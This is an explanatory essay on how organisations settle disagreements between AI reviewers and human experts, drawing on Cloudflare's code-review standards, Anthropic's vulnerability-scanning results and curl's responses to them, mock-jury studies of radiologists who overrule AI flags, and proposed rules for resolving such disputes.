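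Cloudflare acknowledges that its automated reviewers lack information about why engineers designed a system in a certain way, can't confirm that a change leaves other systems working, and miss some bugs that depend on precise timing. A senior engineer who rejects a finding because of the reasons for the design or the effect on other systems may well have a broken-leg fact.

### Rules that people approve first

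Cloudflare has since made part of the reviewer's authority depend on rules that people write. *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* (Reimann, August 2026) explains that any employee who knows the subject can propose a standard. A widening group comments on it in rounds, and then the person who owns the domain (security or a programming language, for example) gives final approval.

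Once a standard is approved, the AI reviewer may point out violations, but only as recommendations. It can block changes only after someone promotes the standard from "approved" to "enforced", a delay that gives teams time to adapt. Even in an enforced standard, statements with the word SHOULD remain advice, while violating one with the word MUST makes the reviewer withhold approval or block the change, depending on how serious the violation is. For example, one MUST rule requires engineers to document, in a standard format, how other programs can call their service.

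By August the reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7 percent. According to the introduction to Reimann's account, the reviewer "blocked 16,000 merges", but in the fuller description it only withheld approval, which may not have prevented a merge.

This arrangement lets engineers argue about some rules directly instead of in every merge request. Whether every service should have documentation in a standard format, for example, depends on what the company wants, so no test can settle it. A senior engineer can sensibly decide it once, after hearing objections, and an author who dislikes the rule can then try to change it. The AI reviewer only has to check whether each change breaks the rule, and it can do this for far more changes than any domain owner could read.

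The author and the reviewer can still disagree on that narrower question. Where a conventional program can check a rule mechanically, Cloudflare supplies one in place of the AI, and it answers in milliseconds. For the remaining cases, Reimann doesn't say how many of the 230,000 violations engineers contested, or how many were real.

### Making the machine prove its claim

An AI reviewer can post a comment with almost no effort, and the developer then has to work out whether it is true. For security vulnerabilities, a software team can instead require whoever reports a flaw to demonstrate it.

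The largest recent body of evidence comes from *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic reports the results of using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to check them. For each finding, a firm, or occasionally Anthropic, tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, someone looks for an existing fix and writes a report to the project's maintainers.

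The checkers had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real, but kept only 1,094 (62.4 percent of the 1,752) at high or critical. They rejected 165 findings and downgraded 493, so they disputed a flaw's severity about three times as often as its existence.

Part of this pattern comes from how Anthropic chose the findings. It included only flaws that the model had rated high or critical, so the group could not include any that the model had rated too low. Later comparisons with the maintainers' own ratings still suggest that the model tends to overstate severity. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compares ratings for published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3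 percent.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers a smaller set of 27 flaws with identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model's severity rating differed from the later one for 14 of them and was too high for 13 of those. One of the eight flaws it rated critical kept that rating.

In two of the downgrades, the model had missed how much access an attacker would already need. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, as critical because an attacker could take control of workflows belonging to others. The maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO rated it medium because the attack required the system's root credential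 and only allowed the attacker to read data.

The maintainers knew how people set up and protect the software, which is hard to learn from source code. Facts like these are good reasons to override a rating, but an outsider should confirm them, since maintainers may prefer a low rating for a flaw in their own product.

### From five vulnerabilities to one

The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program that also runs inside phones, cars and televisions, have published unusually full accounts of such disputes. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report the project received in May from someone who had run the Mythos model on its code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a phrase Stenberg found a little amusing because the AI had done the confirming. After several hours' work, the curl security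 team agreed with one of the five and rated its severity low.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent the project a much longer list. Stenberg goes through it in the same way in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| curl team's verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

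Garrity cites the May result as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure of more than 90 percent real findings. Five findings from one project are too few to test that figure, especially since curl's developers had already used other AI tools to find and fix 200 to 300 bugs. The November list offers a better comparison. Curl's team found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent), but only 5 (11 percent) described a vulnerability, so the scanner's accuracy depends on whether one counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities.

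Shortly before, the curl team had also raised its threshold for calling a flaw even a low-severity vulnerability, because the project was receiving so many. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. But the scanner clearly applied the label too readily, since 80 percent of its vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of those curl had received earlier in 2026.

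The patch suggested in one finding would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the finding warned about. If curl had let the scanner apply its own patches, the program would have become less safe.

The May report also missed at least one vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities (four of medium severity and 14 low) that people found in a community effort after the model had found one. One of the 18 was 25 years old, so it must have been in the code when the model examined it. An automated reviewer can prove that a flaw exists by demonstrating it, but if it reports no others, that is much weaker evidence that none exist.

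### What reproducing a flaw can settle

The two sides can also agree quickly. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in how curl uploads data, found with OSS Scanner. Curl sometimes kept using memory after releasing it, which could let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. The report included a packaged setup that anyone could run to see the failure. According to Stenberg, the security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

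A reproducer is a set of steps or a small program that makes a flaw appear on demand. It can settle a dispute that rank cannot, because the result doesn't depend on who runs it. If a senior developer says the code cannot fail in a certain way, and a junior colleague or an AI system supplies an input that makes it fail, the developer can try the input and see, so nobody has to decide whose judgment to trust on that point. Producing a reproducer was once a difficult part of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says it is now "just a prompt or two".

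A reproducer can prove that a flaw exists, but people still have to judge other questions, such as its severity. The curl team rated the September flaw high instead of critical because the attack depends on an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory that differs between systems. Stenberg thought an attempted attack would most likely cause a crash. The rating required a judgment about how people use curl, which the team could not get from a demonstration in a test setup.

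Sometimes the two sides agree on what the program does but disagree on whether that is a defect. The three findings that curl rejected in May described shortcomings that its documentation already mentions. Running the code would presumably have reproduced the reported behavior, but the disagreement was about what curl promises the programmers who use it. Stenberg also complains of AI-generated reports that combine options in ways nobody would in practice, where the failure may be real but never harm a user.

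The test conditions also need checking. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 72.4 percent of trials. The testers had removed the sandbox, a layer that limits what an attacker can do after breaking into the browser. The experiment proved that the flaws were exploitable without the sandbox, but it didn't measure how often the attacks would work against an ordinary user.

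A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw proves less than a successful one. The checker may have used a different operating system, or the flaw may depend on two events happening at almost the same time. So a failed attempt is a better reason to ask the reporter for more detail than to declare the finding false.

For the judgments that remain, curl has opened the discussion to outsiders. Since October 26, 2026, the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public. Each starts with a label that invites anyone to comment, and the maintainers then give it a severity or mark it as an ordinary bug. They will reconsider if someone makes a convincing argument. Attackers can also read about unfixed flaws this way, so curl still handles high and critical ones in private.

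Code review could borrow part of this. An AI reviewer that flags a possible bug could write a test that fails because of the bug and attach it to the comment. Zhong and colleagues similarly recommend that AI reviewers run tests or build the program before posting a suggestion. That would have prevented the false alarm about the missing prefix, but it would not help with arguments about style or deliberate shortcuts, which made up 42 percent of CodeRabbit's rejections.

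### Too few people to check

Someone still has to run the reproducer, read the report and judge the severity, and there are not enough people to do it. By May 22, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains shows how far they had got by November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
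| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Reviewers had checked about 4,500 findings in a little over five months, or about 27 a day. In that time the number of unreviewed candidates rose from about 21,000 to about 31,600, although the later count may include candidates from models that the earlier one left out. At the same pace, the firms would need about three years to clear the backlog, even if Claude found nothing new.

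The share judged real was 94.2 percent, slightly higher than in May. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The company calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, because reviewers prioritize those that look most serious. So nobody knows how many of the 31,600 unreviewed candidates are real.

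The order of the queue matters more as the queue grows. When reviewers have time to check only one candidate in six, the model's severity rating helps determine which one, and experts have disputed that rating more than any other part of the model's findings. An exaggerated rating wastes a reviewer's time, while a serious flaw that the model rates as low may never get a review. Checking a few low-rated findings at random would show how often the model underrates serious flaws.

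When reports are delayed, some of the checking is wasted. Garrity found 18 published flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. But faster reporting would only move the backlog to maintainers. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write fixes, and Anthropic says a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes an optional fast track that sends findings to a project without human review. It is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. These projects get reports sooner, but their maintainers, rather than Anthropic's reviewers, have to check them.

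That is how the 45 reports reached curl. Stenberg filed them one by one over several days to spare the rest of the team, and the maintainers worked hard to reach a first verdict on each. When Stenberg wrote about it, eleven bugs still needed fixing. The project had been glad to join, and nearly all the findings were correct, but most were so trivial that Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if this continued.

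## How blame and rank affect who prevails

Few medical findings come with anything like a reproducer, so a doctor who doubts a machine's finding usually has to act before anyone knows who is right. The doctor also knows that a court or employer may later ask who was at fault. If one choice is much easier to defend, that can decide the dispute before anyone weighs the evidence.

### What mock jurors make of a rejected flag

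Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much an AI system's finding counts against a doctor who missed the same problem. Brown's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice suits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

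The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. In all five, the radiologist missed the same problem. The first condition did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI system that either flagged the problem or also missed it, and some participants learned how often the system was wrong.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the plaintiff when they heard nothing about AI, compared with 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9 percent when it had flagged it, according to Bettelheim (2026) in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Compared with hearing nothing about AI, learning that it had flagged the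 brain bleed increased support for the plaintiff by about 17 percentage points, while learning that it had missed the bleed reduced support by only about 6.

Some of the extra blame may be fair, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. How good a reason depends on how often such warnings are right. Bettelheim reports that participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had rejected its flag. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate, the share of cases it clears that do have the problem, lowered the share siding with the plaintiff from half to one third. Bernstein suggests this may be because people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect" until they hear otherwise.

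### The overrides that reach a court

Jurors need the error rate because they see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. In the earlier example of a rare problem, only 3.9 percent of the flags that the expert rejected were correct, and only the patients in those cases could sue over a missed diagnosis. For each of those patients, the expert had correctly rejected about 25 other flags that no jury would hear about.

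Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, which predates these AI tools, quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI system's mark on the scan could have the same effect. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on stored images, where a lawyer could later see the mark.

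These experiments can't predict real verdicts. The participants read a short description, while real jurors hear testimony from both sides and argue with one another. There are also few legal precedents, and most malpractice cases settle out of court, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. But lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes matter even in cases that never reach trial.

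### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read the brain-bleed case. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding.

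Among participants who read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7 percent) sided with the plaintiff. Among those who read that the radiologist had examined it once without the AI and again with its result, 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did, which is close to the 56 percent in the first experiment when nobody mentioned AI.

The two versions differed in how many times the radiologist read the scan and in whether the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's. The researchers acknowledge that the first reading alone might explain the benefit. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

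Double reading may protect the doctor without protecting the patient, since the radiologist in this case looked twice and was still wrong. In the heart-sound trial, making their own judgment first also did not help people resist a failing AI. A hospital could therefore introduce double reading and reduce its legal risk, but still miss just as many bleeds and use more of its radiologists' time.

### Blame for following a wrong machine

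A doctor can also be blamed for agreeing with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, explains that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following an incorrect recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The review cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may be a factor.

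Legal scholars once expected following AI to be the greater risk for doctors, because malpractice law favors standard care and a doctor who followed unusual AI advice would be exposed to liability if the patient came to harm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with new participants in the United States and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay jurors.

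Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI recommended | Doctor's response | Dose given | US public | German public | German physicians |
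|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of a standard dose. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice.

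In the second and third rows, the doctor gave a nonstandard dose and the patient came to harm. Americans and German physicians judged the doctor more favorably if the AI had recommended that dose, but the German public made almost no distinction.

All the differences are less than one point, and every average is on the favorable side of the scale. The researchers also excluded almost half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. Still, together with Bernstein's results, the study suggests that a doctor has more to fear from overruling an AI system than from following it. This imbalance could grow. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once an accurate tool becomes part of standard care, a doctor could be negligent for not using it.

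Many doctors do not feel that following an AI system's advice protects them from blame. In *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, a Singapore interview study, 22 doctors (73 percent) said a doctor who follows an AI system's antibiotic advice is liable if the patient gets worse. "You can't blame a machine," said a specialist with 16 years of practice. Another senior specialist thought the hospital was responsible if it had told its doctors to use the tool. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about trusting a machine when a patient later dies by suicide, but also about acting on their own assessment when a tool has flagged the patient.

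### Why more testing looks safe

A doctor who fears blame either way can often order another test, and patients seem to encourage this. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist recommended waiting six months and the AI recommended more imaging at once, 47.9 percent chose to follow the radiologist. When the recommendations were reversed, 64.5 percent followed the radiologist, about the same as when the two agreed or there was no AI.

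Participants also rated the radiologist who wanted less testing than the AI did as a worse doctor, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. The scenario never revealed whether anyone had cancer, so the radiologist lost participants' confidence without making any known mistake. Participants who generally preferred to avoid medical intervention were less happy with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI did, but they made up only 19 percent of the sample.

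Doctors call it defensive medicine when they order tests mainly to protect themselves. Such a test may still be worth doing. The earlier example's $5,150 for each real problem found would be a low price for finding a brain bleed but a high one for finding a harmless cyst. A doctor worried about a lawsuit has a reason to order the scan in both cases, because the doctor would take the blame for a miss, while patients and insurers pay for the many scans that find nothing. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-jury studies, told Penn State that patients also bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

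### Who should pay when the AI is wrong

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that under the AMA's policy, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry insurance and disclose their products' limits. A framework from October, described in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that can shift a vendor's legal costs to its customers.

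The AMA has a reasonable case. An AI system might give plausible advice based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check what information it used. Contracts can also leave doctors with all the responsibility. In an Alabama wrongful-death suit over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

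But the protection, as Bettelheim describes it, covers harm caused by the AI, so it would do little for a radiologist who rejected a correct flag. If lawmakers protect doctors who follow a wrong AI but not those who overrule a correct one, they will give doctors another reason to defer. Letting juries hear the AI's error rate would more directly address the risk doctors face when they overrule it, and the disclosure of performance data that the AMA demands from companies would help make this possible.

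### What the law lets a human do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, or can "disregard, override or reverse the output". High-risk systems include many medical devices and software used in hiring. The people overseeing them must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

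Article 14 was due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that year. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The law does not stop software from approving care. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants broader regulations to keep AI from replacing physician review of coverage decisions.

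The California law specifies who must decide, while Article 14 mainly concerns how companies build the system. It does not say that the human's view should prevail, or stop an employer from disciplining someone who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong. A hospital could also let its physicians override the alert and tell its nurses to follow it, much as some nurses in the union survey described.

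Even people with clear legal authority may be unable to use it. A doctor with two minutes per case may have time to accept a finding but not to investigate it. If a doctor must write an explanation to reject an alert but can accept it with one click, the software makes rejection harder even though the law treats both choices alike.

### Three radiology departments

Doctors with the authority and expertise to overrule AI still have to decide how seriously to take it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital. One department used AI to look for breast cancer, another to look for lung cancer, and the third to estimate children's bone age.

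In all three departments, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgment without giving reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung radiologists regularly took its results into account in their final judgments. They worked out how the AI's finding related to what they saw and knew, a practice the researchers call interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this.

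The radiologists therefore had the final decision in every department, but the AI had a real chance of changing it in only one. The study shows that experts who formally have the final decision may either review the AI's findings carefully or routinely dismiss them. Stubborn personalities alone are unlikely to explain the differences, since they followed department lines. The study doesn't show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses.

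Professionals can also lose authority without losing any particular dispute. In *Make Way for the Algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021) studied a sales organization that introduced an algorithm to predict which customers to approach. The sales staff relied on their personal knowledge of customers and disliked the change, but pretended to go along with it. Their apparent cooperation helped the algorithm's supporters present it as a success, and the organization eventually relied on the models instead of the staff's knowledge. If the staff had openly rejected predictions they thought were wrong, managers would at least have had specific disagreements to check.

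### How rank works in both directions

High rank makes it easier to dismiss a machine's finding. A senior radiologist who signs the report can usually ignore a mark on the scan without explaining why to colleagues. Colleagues may also judge a fellow professional more leniently. German physicians in Tacconelli's study rated the doctor's decisions about two thirds of a point more reasonable than the American public did, averaged across all four versions. They were judging a stranger, and people reviewing their own department head's decisions may be even more lenient.

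Junior staff often have to justify a disagreement that a senior person could settle without giving reasons. Hart, for example, had to refuse a direct instruction. If a nurse resists an alert and the patient gets worse, the nurse has only personal judgment to offer as a defense. Clinicians know that a machine's output can be used against them or to support them. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 health professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation, while two thought the AI could help them justify their decisions.

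High rank also brings more blame. Patients sue the doctor who makes the final decision, which is why the Alabama developer escaped liability. Senior doctors may therefore dismiss findings freely when a lawsuit is unlikely but order another test when a miss could end in court, so their response doesn't show what they think of the evidence.

The review that reported the first English claims supports the modest remedy of having clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. "The system recommended it" would not count as a reason. A senior doctor would then have to explain dismissing a recommendation, and a junior doctor would have to explain agreeing with one. Without such a record, a nurse who follows an alert despite thinking it is wrong looks the same as one who agrees with it.

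## Choosing the rule that settles a disagreement

An organization has to say beforehand whose view takes effect when an automated reviewer and an expert disagree. Medical ethicists have mostly discussed three rules: the clinician defers to the AI, the clinician may overrule it, or another doctor gives a second opinion. The arguments for these rules rest on how doctors ought to reason and who should answer for mistakes, not on trials of the rules.

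### Deferring to the machine

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan has a professional duty to adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. They conclude that if an AI system outperforms the specialist in the same respects, the specialist should adopt its verdict for the same reason.

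The duty is conditional because Bjerring and Busch assume a future system that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than the best doctors. They warn readers to be skeptical of early reports of AI performance. In one of their examples, a system that read retinal scans made errors in 5.5 percent of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patient's history and notes. Bjerring and Busch pass on a reviewer's suggestion that junior doctors may have a stronger duty to follow AI than experienced ones, because they may have less of this information. On that view, seniority matters only to the extent that the senior person knows more about the patient.

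Bjerring and Busch also allow for exceptions, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care. Their main conclusion is a warning about deference. A doctor who follows an AI system that cannot explain its output has little to discuss with the patient, so the doctor meets the duty to be accurate but not the duty to help the patient make an informed choice. They leave that conflict unresolved.

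Pozzi and colleagues describe a milder case for deference that Grote and Berens made in 2020. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system classify a possible skin cancer differently, and each is about equally confident. Grote and Berens think it would seem reasonable to defer to the AI, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But several opinions outweigh one only if they are at least partly independent, and these experts may share blind spots.

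A good record on similar patients makes a correct answer more likely, so Hanhart and Zohar (2026) overstate their objection in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* when they write that a system's accuracy across a population "entails nothing" about whether it classified this patient correctly. Their more useful point is that a model's misses fall on whole groups of patients who were scarce in its training data, in every hospital that runs it, while a radiologist's misses come from that person's fatigue and blind spots. If one such group has 10 percent of all tumours, a model could miss every one of them and still find 90 percent overall, and a hospital that always deferred to it would miss them too.

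### Letting the clinician overrule

Official guidance generally favors the human. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health and the AMA's 2024 principles both call for clinicians to be able to override a system's output, and the AMA allows few exceptions. Most ethicists also lean toward the human. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors in the literature it covered held that physicians will keep their authority and remain responsible for the consequences, even if they delegate many tasks to AI.

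This rule rests on the belief that nobody can be responsible for a decision they do not control. Pozzi and colleagues trace one version of that belief, "meaningful human control", to debates about automated weapons. The rule also saves time, because one doctor can overrule a machine faster than two doctors can confer, and patients may accept AI more readily if a person has the last word.

Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidance leaves the user to decide when an override is necessary. A doctor who distrusts algorithms may find it necessary very often. As an example of the danger, they cite the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after someone overruled a computerized safety system. They say researchers have largely neglected cases in which a doctor harmed a patient by overruling a correct AI. The older studies that linked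 inappropriate overrides of drug alerts to harm provide some of this missing evidence.

A hospital that lets doctors override an automated reviewer has settled who decides. Doctors still need a way to tell a good override from a bad one, and without guidance they will probably fall back on confidence or habit.

### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The doctor in charge makes a diagnosis, and then an AI system examines the same evidence. If the AI agrees, nobody needs to do anything more. If it contradicts the doctor, another physician must give a second opinion.

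One argument is that a disagreement between two doctors differs in kind from one between a doctor and a machine. Two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both realize that they need more evidence. An AI system doesn't respond to a doctor's reasons. Software that highlights the features behind its output is of limited help, because the doctor must interpret those features and brings assumptions to that interpretation. The machine also can't share responsibility. The doctor therefore has to justify rejecting a verdict without being able to examine the reasoning behind it.

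Kempt and Nagel illustrate this with a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the doctor may not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. This is a fair point about responsibility but a weaker one about evidence, since the death does not make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct. The death does give the doctor a good reason to look again, for example by asking for another opinion.

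The workload depends on how often the two sides differ. RT, a trade publication on respiratory therapy, reports a study of more than 32,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8 percent of the scans, so the rule would have required only about 700 second opinions. The radiologists identified 15 percent of the confirmed cases that the software had missed, and a hospital that always deferred to the software would have missed them.

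Disagreement can also fade over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for the same condition. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's flags at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, the share of flags that needed a second opinion would have fallen by more than half. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether this would have been a good thing. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, but if they had just grown tired of contradicting it, patients would have missed second opinions they needed.

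A doctor can also avoid the second opinion by consulting the machine first and fitting the diagnosis to its answer. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge this and suggest designing the system to respond only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, and appealing to professional ethics. The technical remedy seems more dependable, because a doctor may feel much safer after agreeing with the AI.

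Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the rule for treating agreement as unproblematic. They argue that a doctor should have to justify agreeing with an AI as well as disagreeing with it, because both may be wrong and a matching answer can make the doctor more confident in a mistake. But a second opinion on every agreement would use up all the time the AI was supposed to save. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule also assumes doctors are available. Where there are none, they say, the need for care outweighs the worry about who is responsible.

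### Asking what kind of disagreement it is

Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on their invented case of the small lung clot. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr. Parker would only watch the patient, who has chronic kidney disease and has bled before. Clinical guidelines don't settle the disagreement, because very small clots may not always need treatment.

If Parker defers to the AI, a patient who fears bleeding gets the full dose. If Parker overrules it, its recommendation has no effect on the treatment, although it might have prompted a useful compromise. A second opinion takes time, and treatment for an embolism works only if it comes promptly. The second doctor might also prefer a third option, such as a drug that dissolves the clot. The two doctors could discuss their reasons, but they would have three recommendations and no rule for choosing among them.

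Pozzi and colleagues would first ask where the disagreement comes from. Parker and the AI may have different evidence, and then somebody can look for the missing fact or repeat a test. They may have the same evidence but disagree about how to weigh it, such as how much an old bleed should count against a new clot. Or they may differ over which risk is worth taking, and then the patient's wishes matter most. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, only 30.5 percent agreed that the patient should choose which judgment to follow when a doctor and an accurate algorithm differ over treatment, but that is the better answer when the dispute is about values.

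This approach leaves more options than accepting or rejecting the machine's output. A doctor can lower a dose, delay treatment until another test comes back, or refer the patient to a different specialist. Even if Parker decides against the drug, Parker still has to tell the patient about the clot, which is not in dispute.

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules come from a mistaken search for an authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, in which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard other evidence. They think neither doctors nor AI systems should normally have that status in medicine, and conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement.

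Their case shows that one rule can't cover everything, but a hospital still needs a default for the night shift, when nobody has time to analyze the source of a dispute. Someone must also decide which kind of dispute it is, and a senior doctor who has the facts wrong could describe the argument as one about values. A compromise isn't always safer, either. A short course of blood thinners could expose Parker's patient to bleeding and still protect too little against the clot. It seems better to use the type of disagreement to choose among rules than to do without rules.

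### Five rules applied to the same cases

Two more rules are common. The first lets either side stop an action. At Cloudflare, for example, the AI reviewer can block a code change that human reviewers would accept. The second requires both sides to agree before anyone acts on an alarm. Anthropic normally follows this rule for software vulnerabilities, requiring a human reviewer to confirm the model's finding before the company reports it.

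When a dispute is about a yes-or-no fact, the rules can be compared directly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases (1 percent) have a real problem. As in the earlier example, the machine's sensitivity is 90 percent and its specificity is 95 percent, the expert's are 80 and 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Any third reviewer is as accurate as the expert.

| Rule | Real problems caught | False alarms | Human readings |
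|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides | 80 | 990 | 10,000 |
| Machine decides | 90 | 495 | 0 |
| Either can stop | 98 | 1,436 | 9,415 |
| Both must agree | 72 | 50 | 585 |
| Third reviewer settles splits | 93 | 188 | 11,412 |

The last column assumes that nobody reads a case when reading it could not change the result. If both must agree, for example, the expert needs to read only the 585 cases that the machine flags.

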